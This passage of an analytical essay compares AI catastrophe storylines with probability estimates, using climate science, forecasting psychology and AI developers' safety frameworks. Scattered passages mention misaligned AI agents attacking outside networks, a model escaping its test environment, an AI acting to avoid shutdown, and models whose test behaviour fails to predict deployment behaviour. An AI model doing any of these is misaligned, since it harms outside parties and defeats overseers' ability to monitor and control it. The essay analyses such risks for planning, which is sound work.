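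The reply is weaker when changing one link changes others. If breaking into a network costs $168, more people may try it, so the analyst has to raise the estimated number of attackers as well as the chance of success. Gathering new evidence also takes time. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in four days in November and published the results on 1 December. The laboratory trial ran for eight weeks in 2025, and its results appeared six months after it ended. Analysts can keep a hacking storyline fairly current, but the evidence for a biological one will usually be about AI that people no longer use.

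### How far the contrast holds

Misuse suits the climate method better in one important way, because intent and the number of attackers, which are among the least understood parts, come at the beginning. A writer can make them the condition, as climate scientists do with the winds, and then trace causal links that researchers can test. In the misalignment storyline, the least understood parts came at the end, so a writer could not make them the condition without assuming most of the catastrophe.

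Neither misuse storyline has good evidence for every step. The evidence for the hacking storyline is strong in the middle but runs out near the end, at roughly the same place as in the misalignment storyline. No cyberattack, WannaCry included, has come close to killing millions. The biological storyline has strong evidence for its end, since COVID-19 showed that a new virus can kill millions of people worldwide, but the evidence that AI would enable someone to make and release one is weak.

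The two kinds of storyline also share some evidence. AISI gave its models a goal and left them to work out how to achieve it, and an AI pursuing its own goal would need the same abilities. Conversely, the misaligned agents that attacked outside companies in the summer of 2026 showed what AI can do to real networks, which is also relevant to misuse.

The two kinds of storyline differ most in how clear the motive is. Investigators still disagree about what OpenAI's agents were trying to achieve, but a gang that locks a hospital's records clearly wants a ransom. The gang also has a reason to restore the records once the hospital has paid, which makes recovery more likely in the best-documented kind of attack. That reason doesn't apply to an attacker who wants people to die.

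## Do detailed stories distort judgement?

A clear motive makes a storyline easier to believe, and can make it seem more likely than it is. In a experiment that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1983, 171 students read about a fictional businessman with a conviction for smuggling, then ranked how likely the police were to find out various things about him. For half of the students, the list included the statement that he had killed one of his employees. For the others, it said he had killed an employee "to prevent him from talking to the police". In the first group, 23 per cent thought the killing more likely than that he was a drug addict, compared with half of the second group. Yet the second statement cannot be more likely than the first, because he could have killed an employee for other reasons.

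Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy. People commit it when they judge two things more likely to be true together than one of them is to be true at all. For any two events A and B, the rule is:

P(A and B) ≤ P(B)

Professional forecasters broke the rule too. At a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people. Most were professional analysts, and many used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance of both that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The geometric mean, which limits the influence of extreme answers, was 0.14 per cent for the first group and 0.47 per cent for the second. The forecasters rated the more detailed event more than three times as likely.

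### From condition to conclusion

Like a storyline, the Polish example gives a condition and then its consequence. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people naturally judge how likely an effect is given its cause, and that this higher figure raises their estimate of both happening. To look for this, they asked students what percentage of the men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. Almost two-thirds wrongly gave the second group a higher figure than the first, putting it at 45 per cent on average. Other students, asked for the rate of heart attacks among men over 55, gave an average of 59 per cent. The conditional question may have influenced the students who made the error, but their lower average means they had not simply answered it.

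A reader of an AI storyline could make the same mistake. Strong evidence that a grid failure would kill people might make the failure itself seem likely, even if the writer says nothing about its probability.

In the forum post *Conjunction Fallacy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky warned that detailed stories can distort judgement, and asked readers how many details their favourite futurist adds to a prediction. That warning and his later one about the multiple-stage fallacy can both be right, because people may overestimate the probability of a good story when they judge it by general impression, and may underestimate it when they multiply a dozen cautious estimates.

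We can't tell from the Istanbul result which group was further from the truth. The people who read about Poland may have guessed too high, or the others may have guessed too low because they hadn't thought of anything that could cause a break in relations. If the others guessed too low, the story helped. The gap was smaller for a 30 per cent fall in American oil consumption, which people put at 0.22 per cent on its own and 0.36 per cent with a dramatic rise in prices. Tversky and Kahneman suspect that people thought of prices without being prompted. A storyline may therefore change readers' minds most when its condition would not have occurred to them, which is also when they have most to learn from it.

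Later studies have confirmed the fallacy, but not in every case. In *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (2021), Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues repeated two earlier tests with 1,032 people. Participants read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. One group guessed that about 10 in 100 people like her would be bank tellers, while another guessed that about 19 would be bank tellers and feminists. A second sketch described James, the rebellious son of a musician and a painter. Participants guessed that 18 in 100 people like him would be Republicans and that 15 would be Republicans and artists, so there was no sign of the fallacy. Both sketches test stereotypes rather than causes, so they are only indirect evidence about storylines.

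Carelessness doesn't fully explain the error. *The effect of incentivization on the conjunction fallacy in judgments* (Yechiam and Zeif, 2023) combined studies with 3,276 participants and found that rewarding correct answers raised the average share of people who got them right only from 45 to 55 per cent.

### The effect of imagining

Picturing an outcome can make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 American presidential election, Carroll (1978, *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*) asked 97 students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Students who imagined a Carter victory rated his chances higher than students who imagined a Ford victory did. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or bad season for a successful college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season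 game, but they did not predict a better win-loss record.

Some of Carroll's students also had to explain the outcome they had imagined, but this made no difference to how likely they thought it was. If AI storylines work the same way, a careful causal account may be no more persuasive than a vivid picture. Finding a storyline increasingly convincing is not evidence that its links are sound.

Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter found in 1982 that imagining can also affect what people do. Participants who imagined winning a contest or being arrested came to think that event more likely to happen to them. Homeowners who imagined enjoying cable television were later more likely to subscribe. This finding may not carry over to AI catastrophe, because the end of civilisation is much harder to picture than an evening of television. *The implicit power of positive thinking* also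 points out that research on expectations has relied heavily on self-reports.

### Tetlock's experts

Scenario consultants tell businesses that imagining a wider range of futures will make them less overconfident. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested this on political experts, and the economist Bryan Caplan summarised the results on Econlib (2006). The experts imagined various ways Canada might break up and the Japanese economy might develop. Before the exercise, their probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to about 100 per cent. Afterwards, the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158 per cent. Each outcome seemed more likely once the expert had thought about how it could happen.

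The experts also became less accurate, because they had raised their probabilities for events that did not happen. The most affected were specialists Tetlock called "foxes", open-minded people who usually forecast better than "hedgehogs", who rely on a single theory. The hedgehogs did better this time because they dismissed the odder scenarios.

Probabilities that add up to 158 per cent are wrong whatever happens to Canada. The loss of accuracy is harder to interpret, because it depended partly on Canada staying together. If Tetlock had run the same exercise on the Soviet Union in the late 1980s, experts who took strange possibilities seriously might have done better. Also, unlike the experts in his exercise, readers of a conditional storyline are not asked for a probability, although they may form one anyway.

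### Risks that people ignore

Tversky and Kahneman also introduced the availability heuristic, in which people judge how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind. It may explain why imagining an election result makes it seem more likely. It may also explain why people neglect dangers they have never experienced, and this neglect is the main psychological argument for storylines. Shepherd and colleagues point out that the Netherlands built the Delta Works, and Britain the Thames Barrier, only after the North Sea flood of 1953.

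The main example is New York's South Ferry station, which the city built without substantial flood defences, at essentially the same height as the old station next door. Hurricane Sandy then flooded it, and repairing it cost about as much as building it. Officials could have read the first warning 14 years before the station opened, so a lack of information doesn't explain the decision to build it that way.

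But the warnings came from studies of imaginary storms, so the city had ignored storylines as well as statistics. The same studies did help crews save signal equipment from the tunnels, and the city invested much more in flood control after the hurricane. Imagining a disaster may be enough to change an emergency plan, but large spending usually comes only after a disaster has happened.

Shepherd and colleagues describe another possible success. A popular magazine article about an earthquake and tsunami in the Pacific Northwest seems to have prompted the American government to organise preparations. Many readers would have remembered Japan's 2011 disaster, which may have added to the article's effect.

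They also cite the psychologists Robin Hogarth and Emre Soyer, who argue that "simulated experience" conveys risk better than statistics. In Hogarth and Soyer's method, people watch a simulation produce many outcomes, one after another, and see how often each occurs, whereas a storyline usually presents one outcome. The method is therefore a better argument for showing people a hundred simulated years of a power grid, most of them uneventful, than for describing a single catastrophic year.

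A direct test for AI would give one group a storyline, another a probability and a third both. Researchers could then compare what people remembered, how likely they thought a catastrophe was and how much they would pay for a safeguard. They would also need to know whether any change in people's estimates was an improvement, which is harder. Before Sandy, a vivid story would have pushed New York's officials in the right direction. With AI, nobody yet knows whether a story that raised everyone's estimate would correct the skeptics and mislead people who are already concerned, or the reverse.

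### Who picks the stories?

A collection of sound storylines could still mislead, because somebody chose which ones to write. Tversky and Kahneman explain why that person might prefer a detailed story. A forecast of 6 to 9 per cent inflation is less likely to be right than a forecast of 3 to 12 per cent, but it is more useful if it is right. People who want to be informative accept some risk of error in order to say more. A Russian invasion followed by a diplomatic crisis also makes a better story than a diplomatic crisis alone.

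Writers have little control over how people retell their stories. Townend, Baden and colleagues (2025), in *Anticipating futures*, argue that public narratives change as people engage with them, and that others can hijack them. For example, someone who recommends *AI 2027* to a friend may mention only the ending in which AI kills nearly everyone. The more often people repeat that ending, the more easily it comes to mind, and the more likely it may seem. Townend and colleagues drew on workshops and earlier research and did not measure how stories spread, so this account is plausible but largely untested.

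A writer's own theory can also limit which storylines they consider. Tetlock and Lebow (2001), in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, studied professional observers of world politics. Those strongly committed to a theory were more likely to reject suggestions that history had nearly turned out differently, if their theory already explained what had happened. People who see AI as a tool, or who are sure it will seek power, may overlook futures that don't fit their view, as Herrington's group almost overlooked harm done by mistake.

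Some dangers are hard to turn into a story. Tversky and Kahneman warn that scenarios favour outcomes reached through a series of likely steps over equally probable outcomes that can happen in many unlikely ways. Suppose a power grid has 50 independent faults, each with a 0.2 per cent chance of causing a blackout this year. Together they make a blackout about 9.5 per cent likely, but no single fault would make a good story. A writer might choose a cyberattack with a 2 per cent chance instead, and the government might then prepare for the smaller danger.

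Storylines also leave out events that nobody has imagined. Townend and colleagues list the creation of the internet and financial crashes among the events that can upset earlier scenarios, and note that formal methods often fail to foresee them. A collection of AI storylines is therefore not a representative sample of possible futures. If nine out of ten end in disaster, that is very weak evidence about the chance of disaster, because the proportion largely reflects what people choose to write.

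### Several storylines at once

One partial remedy is to publish several storylines together, including some that end well. In a benign version of the power-grid example, engineers might restart the grid by hand the same afternoon. Carroll's students became more optimistic or pessimistic depending on what they imagined, so a benign story might offset a frightening one. But Tetlock's experts considered several futures and gave too much probability to the whole set, so a varied set of stories can still distort judgement.

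*Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty* repeated earlier experiments with 603 Americans and mostly confirmed that small changes in how a question divides the possibilities can shift people's estimates. Someone who knows little about a subject may start by treating every option as equally likely. A set of storylines with three disasters and one happy ending could then make disaster seem three times as likely as safety. It would probably be better to show, at each point in a storyline, what could prevent the next step, so that readers see the ways out as part of the same story.

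Readers who then give probabilities can at least check that these add up. In a later forecasting tournament, Tetlock and his colleagues gave forecasters less than an hour of training a year. Some learned to develop scenarios, which included identifying what drives events, considering best and worst cases, and making the probabilities of all the options add up to 100 per cent. In *Better forecasting*, Collins notes little evidence that training people to overcome their biases improves their decisions, and calls this training a rare exception.

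Arithmetic can also help after people have given their answers. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* describes adjusting each analyst's probabilities to make them consistent, then combining them across analysts. Together, the two steps cut the average error by 61 per cent.

### Evidence and refutation

A writer can also state the evidence for each link, so that readers judge the parts before the whole. Results from the heart-attack question offer some support for this. In the original version, 65 per cent of students made the error. That fell to 31 per cent when Tversky and Kahneman began by asking what percentage of the men were over 55, to 25 per cent when they asked for numbers of men out of 100 instead of percentages, and to 11 per cent when they did both. Putting the condition in a separate sentence and asking readers to think about it before they go on might have some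 of the same effect, even if nobody can estimate the condition's probability.

Setting out the evidence does not guarantee better judgement, though. Intelligence agencies teach a technique called analysis of competing hypotheses, in which analysts list the possible explanations and compare each piece of evidence with all of them. The study that reported the 61 per cent improvement found that the technique itself did not make analysts more accurate. Analysts changed their probabilities when a possibility was split into its parts, whether or not they used the technique.

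Townend and colleagues recommend distinguishing between what is known, what is probable, what is a matter of judgement and what is speculation. This would be especially useful for motives. Tversky and Kahneman observe that a lawyer can make a case more coherent by guessing at an unknown motive, but the guess can only make the full account less likely. Someone writing a power-grid storyline could label the AI's motive as a guess or leave it out, since the hospitals run out of fuel at the same rate whether the AI is trying to avoid being switched off or is balancing the supply badly.

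Finally, a writer can name in advance the observations that would refute each link. The grid storyline would fail if engineers repeatedly restarted a realistic copy of the grid before the hospitals' reserves ran out. A hacking storyline would be less plausible if defenders regularly caught the best AI models in tests where the defenders could respond. Committing to these observations beforehand makes it harder to produce the just-so stories that climate scientists warn about, because the writer can't adjust the explanation to fit the result.

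The writer must also accept the result when a link fails its test. Replacing that link creates a new storyline, which needs its own evidence. Testing is least effective at the end of the chain, because nobody can safely test whether humanity would recover from a collapse. A writer can only test parts of such a claim, such as how long a city can feed itself without electricity, and say plainly that the rest is conjecture.

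## Can decisions be made without the headline probability?

Planners often have to act on a storyline even though they disagree about how likely its condition is and can't test its last links. The textbook method is to choose the action with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. This doesn't help planners much when they lack good probabilities. Hopster (2021), in *Climate Change, Uncertainty and Policy*, describes a dispute about what to do in that situation. Some philosophers would estimate the probabilities as well as possible and use the method anyway. Critics reply that this produces false precision, or leads to arguments about the figures that prevent a decision.

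Hopster also describes two families of methods for deep uncertainty, where experts cannot agree on the probabilities, the model or the list of possible outcomes. One is used to find robust choices and the other to find plans that can adapt. Both can use storylines, as can a simpler method, the stress test.

### Stress tests, robust choices and adaptive plans

In a stress test, planners suppose that something bad happens and see which parts of their system fail. Shepherd and colleagues describe how insurers do this with computer models built to estimate probabilities. The insurers feed in a single past storm, or a worse version of it, and work out what it would cost them if it struck the properties they insure today.

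Shepherd and colleagues also suggest a card game for infrastructure managers. Each card describes a weather event, and the players discuss what it would do to their own systems and to one another's, without knowing which card comes next. At the end they pick the events that would require substantial investment to withstand, and only those need a full risk assessment. A stress test like this can therefore show planners which probabilities are worth estimating.

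Robust decision making goes further and compares several plans across many futures. Planners look for a plan that gives acceptable results in a wide range of plausible futures, even if another plan would do better in the most likely future. *Water Utility Framework* divides the work into five steps. A water company agrees with the people involved on what matters, simulates its system under many conditions, finds where the system is vulnerable, designs options to address those weaknesses, and weighs the trade-offs between those options.

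Hopster distinguishes three meanings of robustness: a fixed policy that works in almost any situation, a system that recovers quickly from whatever happens, and a plan designed for the worst case. All three depend on what planners can imagine, which may not match what can really happen.

An adaptive plan leaves some choices for later and specifies what would prompt them. A town might build a low flood wall on foundations strong enough for a higher one, and agree to raise it once the river passes a certain mark three times in ten years. The council can follow this plan without predicting when that will happen, as long as it keeps measuring the river.

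### A drought agreement in Colorado

Denver's water utility serves about 1.3 million people and brings more than 40 per cent of their water through tunnels from the upper Colorado River, on the far side of the Rocky Mountains. The Shoshone hydroelectric plant, downstream, has an older right to the river, so when the river is low, the utility must stop taking water or replace what it takes. Under a 2006 agreement, in drought years the plant's owner halves its claim from 40 to 20 cubic metres a second between mid-March and late May, and Denver compensates the owner for lost electricity.

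Yates, Miller and colleagues (2015), in *Decision-centric adaptation appraisal for water management across Colorado's Continental Divide*, tested whether this agreement would help in a warmer climate. They simulated 30 years of weather for each of three storylines and for a climate like that of recent decades.

| Storyline | Rain and snow | Warming | Years in which the agreement applied |
|---|---|---|---|
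| Recent climate | No change | None | 2 of 30 |
| Mild warming | No change | 2°C | 3 of 30 |
| Dust on snow | 10% less | 1°C | 7 of 30 |
| Dying forest | 20% less | 2°C | 17 of 30 |

In the dust storyline, drier land sends more dust onto the mountain snow, darkening it so that it melts sooner. In the forest storyline, milder winters let more tree-killing beetles survive, and scrub replaces part of the forest above two reservoirs. Yates and colleagues did not give any of the storylines a probability.

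The agreement hardly helped in any of the storylines. In the forest storyline the river's annual flow at the plant fell by 38 per cent, but the agreement increased the water Denver could bring through its tunnels by less than 1 per cent. The agreement makes a difference only when the river flows at between 20 and 40 cubic metres a second. Below that range even the reduced claim takes all the water, and above it the plant already has its full share. During the spring melt the flow passes through that range in about three weeks.

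Yates and colleagues concluded that Colorado's water managers would need other protection. They also expected little from a newer plan to begin the arrangement in November during severe droughts. They appraised the agreement but don't report that Denver gave it up or chose a replacement. They could reach their conclusion without probabilities because the agreement did badly in every storyline. If it had done well in one, the managers would have had to decide how seriously to take that storyline.

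### High-end sea levels in the Netherlands

Much of the Netherlands would be under water without its flood defences, so its planners need to know how far the sea could rise. Shepherd and colleagues describe how researchers studying this question for the Dutch Delta Commission divided sea-level rise into its causes and wrote a plausible account of how each might develop under extreme global warming. The researchers also set out the evidence for each account, whether from models, observations, the distant past or expert judgement, so that other scientists could challenge it.

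Another team later used a similar method and projected an even larger rise. In response, the Delta Programme, which plans the Netherlands' flood defences, commissioned a study of what that rise would mean for the country's safety, though the storyline had not yet led to a decision to build.

Dutch planners call their approach adaptive delta management. They expect to change their strategy when new evidence or events require it, and they rely on monitoring to know when. This can work only if a warning comes early enough for engineers to act. The sea usually rises slowly, which gives them time. But the second team's results also show that a "high-end" account is not necessarily the worst case.

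### If-then commitments

Some AI developers have adopted similar plans. In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Holden Karnofsky proposed that developers commit in advance to particular safeguards if their models gain particular dangerous abilities. If a model could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, for example, its developer would have to ensure that users could not easily get that help. A developer without adequate safeguards would have to delay the model until it had them.

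People who disagree about when such a model will arrive, or whether it ever will, can still agree on a commitment like this. Suppose a developer promises to pause if condition C occurs. The pause would cost K and reduce the probability of a catastrophe, given C, by r. The catastrophe would cost L. On a simple comparison of expected costs and benefits, the promise is worth making if:

P(C) × r × L > P(C) × K

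Both sides contain P(C), because the developer pays for the pause only if the condition occurs. As long as P(C) is above zero, it cancels:

r × L > K

Suppose a developer promises to pause if condition C occurs, and that pausing under C would cost £1 billion and reduce the chance of a £1 trillion catastrophe by one percentage point. The expected benefit of that pause is £10 billion, so the promise is worth making whether C is 1 per cent or 90 per cent likely. If the developer had to pause now, before knowing whether C would occur, the pause would be worthwhile only if P(C) were above 10 per cent.

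The cancellation works only if the developer can tell that the condition has occurred and still has time to respond. Developers can test whether a model is able to break into computer networks, but they can't yet test reliably whether it has aims they did not intend. If-then commitments therefore suit misuse better than misalignment. Some safeguards also take months to prepare, and the developer has to pay for this whether or not the condition occurs.

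### What companies and the EU require

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published policies and reports that these policies commonly set levels of AI ability that require new safeguards. The link to storylines is especially clear in version 2 of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, from April 2026, which starts with catastrophic outcomes and works back to "threat scenarios" that could produce them. In one, AI helps someone break into an organisation with typical security in much less time or for much less money than the attack would otherwise take, causing mass casualties or huge financial losses.

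Meta includes an outcome only if it is "plausible", meaning that Meta can identify a causal pathway to it and simulate at least one scenario along that pathway. The outcome must also be catastrophic, impossible to achieve in the same way without general-purpose AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. These rules exclude catastrophes that develop gradually, which Meta says it addresses elsewhere.

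Meta's framework contains many percentages, but none is a probability of catastrophe. For example, a model that solves at least 75 per cent of the simple hacking challenges in any category, with ten attempts at each, must take harder tests. Meta provisionally rates the model as high-risk until those tests are complete. Meta reported in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) that its Muse Spark model did not have the autonomy needed to pose a risk of loss of control.

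Meta's storyline for loss of control stops before the catastrophe. Meta tests for whether people can no longer evaluate an AI before releasing it, or can no longer monitor it in use, and assumes that either would eventually lead to catastrophic harm. It therefore doesn't have to predict a particular disaster, but it takes for granted the links in a misalignment storyline that have the least evidence. Meta also treats AI control of physical infrastructure, such as power grids, as an emerging risk that it cannot yet test well enough to include in its thresholds.

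In the European Union, risk scenarios are part of a voluntary code that developers can follow to comply with the AI Act. The EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers may also comply in other ways, and that the Commission's power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models would begin in August 2026. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) has a safety chapter for developers of models that pose "systemic" risks. One of its measures, quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), requires them to model those risks using state-of-the-art methods "informed by predefined risk scenarios".

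The code does not give a probability of catastrophe either, but it requires developers to estimate how likely and how severe each systemic risk is. They may answer in words such as "unlikely". The companies that signed it are also discussing when AI might reach riskier levels of ability. According to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*, one proposal was to combine their estimates into a forecast for the whole industry. European regulators evidently want both scenarios and some judgement of likelihood.

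### Does "plausible" hide a probability?

Critics of storylines can accept everything the Colorado study did and still say that it left out the difficult decisions. A government has to divide one budget between floods, epidemics and AI, and some precautions, like the £1 billion pause that a developer must pay for in advance, are worth taking only if catastrophe is likely enough.

The critics' most serious charge is that storyline writers use probabilities without admitting it. Nobody can test a plan against every imaginable future, so someone has to choose the plausible ones. Shepherd and colleagues explain that in Colorado, "plausible" meant that a storyline was consistent and lay within the range of existing climate models. The drought agreement would have looked much better in a future where the spring melt stayed between 20 and 40 cubic metres a second for two months. It was reasonable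 to leave that future out, but probably because such a spring seems unlikely.

Similarly, Meta leaves nuclear weapons out of its thresholds because an attacker would struggle to get the materials, even with an AI's instructions. This is a causal argument, but it is also a reason to think an attack is unlikely. Elsewhere Meta compares likelihoods explicitly, writing that biological and cyber catastrophes are more likely to come from people misusing models it has released.

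A company's risk limit is harder to challenge when it is unstated. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve companies' policies with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. No company stated the maximum risk it would accept as both a probability and a severity. OpenAI, for example, defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, but did not make clear what probability of such harm it would accept. Stelling and colleagues argue that a company without a stated limit still sets one through the safeguards it chooses, and that outsiders then struggle to notice if that limit changes.

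Meta's new version, released after that assessment, changes the response to a model in its highest risk category from "Stop" in 2025 to "Develop with Mitigations", provided that catastrophic risks are within "acceptable levels", which Meta does not quantify. To be put in one of the two highest categories, a model previously had to be essential to a threat scenario, but now it usually has to be only a material factor. The first change looks looser and the second stricter, so without a stated probability an outsider can't tell whether Meta now accepts more risk or less.

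### Possible without being probable

In *Arguing for and interpreting epistemic possibilities in climate science*, the philosopher Joel Katzav denies that a judgement of possibility has to be a disguised probability. He notes that climate models get many things right and some things wrong. To get trustworthy probabilities from them, scientists would need to know what those successes and failures imply about the predictions they are unsure of. But they mainly have to use the models themselves to work this out, so the probabilities may be wrong by an unknown amount.

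Katzav's example is the Atlantic overturning circulation, a system of currents that carries warm water north. Models from around 2010 could simulate its collapse this century only if scientists added about ten times as much fresh water as had probably caused past collapses. Scientists knew this was a serious flaw, but nobody could say how much it distorted the forecasts. A low probability from those models would have been a poor reason to ignore the risk of collapse, and Katzav thinks ignoring it on that basis would have been irresponsible even if no better assessment existed.

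Something is commonly defined as possible if we don't recognise that our knowledge rules it out. Katzav wants a stricter test. A possibility must be consistent with knowledge that is approximately right about the basic way things are, and it should correspond to something the climate really has the potential to do. Scientists can then rank some possibilities as more remote than others.

Another philosopher, Corey Dethier, objects that a simplified model can still be reliable, and that the best probabilities available may be the ones to use. Katzav answers that even the best available method is not good enough if it may be badly wrong and governments rely on it for important policies.

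Katzav shows that "plausible" can mean something distinct from "likely". A planner can say that a flood is consistent with physics and with the shape of a valley without any view on how often it will happen. But Katzav doesn't discuss how to make decisions with such possibilities. If officials ignore the ones ranked as most remote, they are using the ranking much like a rough scale of likelihood.

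The test is also less useful for AI. Engineers know how long hospital generators run and how a power grid restarts, so they can reject some stories about blackouts. Researchers know much less about what determines the aims of a future AI system. Almost any story about those aims is consistent with what they know, so the test would exclude very few.

### Good enough in most futures

In *Tough Enough?* (2022), Andreas Mogensen and David Thorstad defend robust satisficing, a rule under which planners choose an option that is good enough across a wide range of futures rather than the best option according to one uncertain forecast. They take seriously the worry that this rule sounds sensible only because people implicitly assume that a plan which works in more futures is more likely to work. They also ask why planners should settle for "good enough" when they could look for the best option and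 still give weight to robustness.

Part of their defence draws on voting theory. In approval voting, each voter approves as many candidates as they like, and the candidate with the most approvals wins. Planners can treat each future as a voter that approves every plan with an acceptable result in that future. They can then choose the plan with the most approvals without deciding how likely each future is, or how much better one acceptable result is than another.

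But planners write their own list of futures, unlike the fixed list of voters in an election, so splitting one future into three similar ones gives it three votes. Planners also have to decide what counts as acceptable, and a small change in that standard can change which plan wins. The rule is most convincing when one plan does at least as well as the others in every future, because then neither problem affects the choice.

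### Delaying a training run

Suppose a developer is about to train its most powerful model yet. Its researchers have written a storyline in which the model breaks out of its test environment and attacks outside networks before anyone notices. They propose delaying training for three months to strengthen the safeguards. The company can afford the delay, but it would lose revenue and its customers would have to wait for a better product.

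| Future | Train now | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| The model is safe and no rival catches up | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| The model would break out, and three months is enough to prevent it | Unacceptable | Acceptable |
| The model would break out, and three months is not enough | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
| The model is safe, but a less careful rival uses the delay to build a dangerous one first | Acceptable | Unacceptable |

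Without the last row, delaying is at least as good as training now in every future. The developer could then choose to delay without estimating any probability, as long as it really finds what it would lose by delaying acceptable. Adding the last row makes each option acceptable in two of the four futures. If someone lists two possible rivals on separate rows, training now is acceptable in three futures and delaying in only two, though nothing about the world has changed.

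The critics are right about this choice. The developer has to judge whether the second future is more likely than the fourth, and it can't do that from its storyline about a breakout. But it couldn't do that from a headline probability either. Two people could both put p(doom) at 10 per cent but give the developer opposite advice, because one thinks the main danger is this company's model and the other thinks it is a rival's.

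The developer could learn more by finding out what its engineers would do during the three-month delay and whether that would work. The engineers could use existing models to try to break out of the present test environment, repair the weaknesses they find and try again. A three-month delay is hard to justify if most of the repairs take two weeks, and it may achieve little if they take a year.

The company also needs to know when the danger begins. If the model could do serious harm only after release, the company could train it now and delay the release. A delay would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which happened during testing.

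A third option is to start training and stop if tests show a dangerous ability. The company would then face most of the delay only if that ability appeared, so it would have less need to estimate how likely that was. But it would have to trust its tests. In one of Meta's threat scenarios, a model's behaviour in tests consistently fails to predict its behaviour in use, and the company might then never get the signal to stop. Dutch planners can expect years of warning from changes in the sea, but the company would have to find out how much a model's abilities can grow between tests, and whether its staff could stop the run and secure the model in that time.

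Finally, the developer needs evidence about how close its rivals are, how careful they are, and whether they would delay if it did. An agreement to pause together, with a way for each company to check on the others, would make the fourth future much less likely. Without such an agreement, the developer still has to compare the danger from its own model with the danger from a rival's, even if it never puts a number on either.

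## Can storylines and probabilities be combined?

A developer deciding whether to delay a training run has to weigh a storyline about its own model against one about a rival's. The comparison would be easier if each storyline came with even a rough likelihood. Climate scientists have begun to estimate such likelihoods by counting how often a storyline's weather occurs in simulations. For AI, researchers have proposed asking insurers to price imagined disasters, reporting the strength of the evidence alongside a probability, and estimating the chance that every route to safety fails.

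### Counting heatwaves in simulated years

In late July 2018 high pressure settled over Scandinavia and central Europe, blocked the usual westerly winds and brought more than two weeks of extreme heat. In *A combined storyline-statistical approach for conditional extreme event attribution*, León-FonFay, Lemburg and colleagues (2026) first reran the heatwave with the same large-scale winds in cooler and warmer climates, much as other scientists had rerun Storm Boris. This showed how hot the heatwave would have been in each climate, but not how likely it would have been.

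To estimate the likelihood, they turned to a second set of simulations, with 1,000 simulated years for each level of warming. They searched the summers for five-day periods when the pressure pattern resembled the one just before the heatwave's peak. Writing C for the pattern and E for a heatwave at least as intense as the one in the storyline, they then calculated:

P(E and C) = P(C) × P(E | C)

In simulations of today's climate, the pattern appeared about 250 times, or roughly once every four years. About 1.6 per cent of those cases were as hot as 2018. Multiplying these two frequencies gives an annual probability of 0.4 per cent, or one year in 250. A smooth curve fitted to the simulated temperatures gives one year in 277.

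They measured intensity as the average number of degrees by which daily highs exceeded a local threshold. Only the hottest 5 per cent of days at that time of year passed this threshold between 1985 and 2014.

| Global warming since preindustrial times | Intensity of the rerun heatwave | Chance per year of one at least as intense, with the same pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Today's level | 2.2°C | 1 in 277 |
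| 2°C | 4.1°C | 1 in 112 |
| 3°C | 5.4°C | 1 in 58 |
| 4°C | 6.6°C | 1 in 26 |

The 6.6°C heatwave would be about ten times as common in its own climate as the real one is today, a difference that the reruns alone don't show. León-FonFay and colleagues suspect that dry soil partly explains the higher frequency. The reruns follow one summer, while the wider search also finds summers in which the same pressure pattern occurred over drier ground. A storyline built from a single past event can therefore miss worse events that the same weather could produce.

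The main weakness is the figure for P(C). The pattern was about equally common at every level of warming, but that result depends on how the model simulates changes in the winds, and scientists adopted storylines to avoid relying on such simulations. León-FonFay and colleagues note that nearly all current models underestimate how fast heat extremes are growing in western Europe, mostly because they underestimate the contribution of the winds. The present-day estimate is also based on only four cases (1.6 per cent of 250).

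The probability also depends on how the event is defined. Other studies counted any comparable heatwave, regardless of the winds. In a world two degrees warmer, one of them estimated the chance of matching 2018 at 10 per cent a year, while another, which measured accumulated heat, estimated it at 96 per cent.

A machine-learning method avoids estimating P(C). In *Probabilistic storyline attribution using machine learning*, Loer, Schillinger and Sippel (2026) trained a neural network on 90 runs of a climate model to predict the range of European temperatures that can accompany a given pressure pattern at a given level of global warming. They then gave it the pattern from 11 August 2003, during that year's heatwave, and used it to generate 100 possible temperature maps for each of several climates.

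Given that pattern, warming had made the heat over France about 1.3°C more intense by 2003, and had made heat that extreme 5.7 times as likely as in preindustrial times. Given the same pattern, heat that extreme would be 2.1 times as likely in the climate expected in 2028 as it was in 2003, and 3.2 times as likely in the climate expected in 2053.

The network can do this without finding close matches for the weather, which are scarce for the rarest events. But a set of 100 maps may contain few or no cases of the most extreme heat, which makes the ratios very uncertain. The network also learned from a single climate model, and Loer and colleagues present it as a proof of concept. The ratios are conditional on the winds of 2003, so they don't measure how often similar winds will occur.

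AI researchers could copy part of this. Engineers could simulate a power-grid failure a thousand times and count how often hospitals ran out of fuel, which would help estimate P(H | C). Estimating P(C) the same way would require a thousand simulated histories of how companies build AI and how utilities adopt it. No existing model of those decisions is as trustworthy as the models of the winds, which are themselves doubtful.

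### Asking insurers to price a catastrophe

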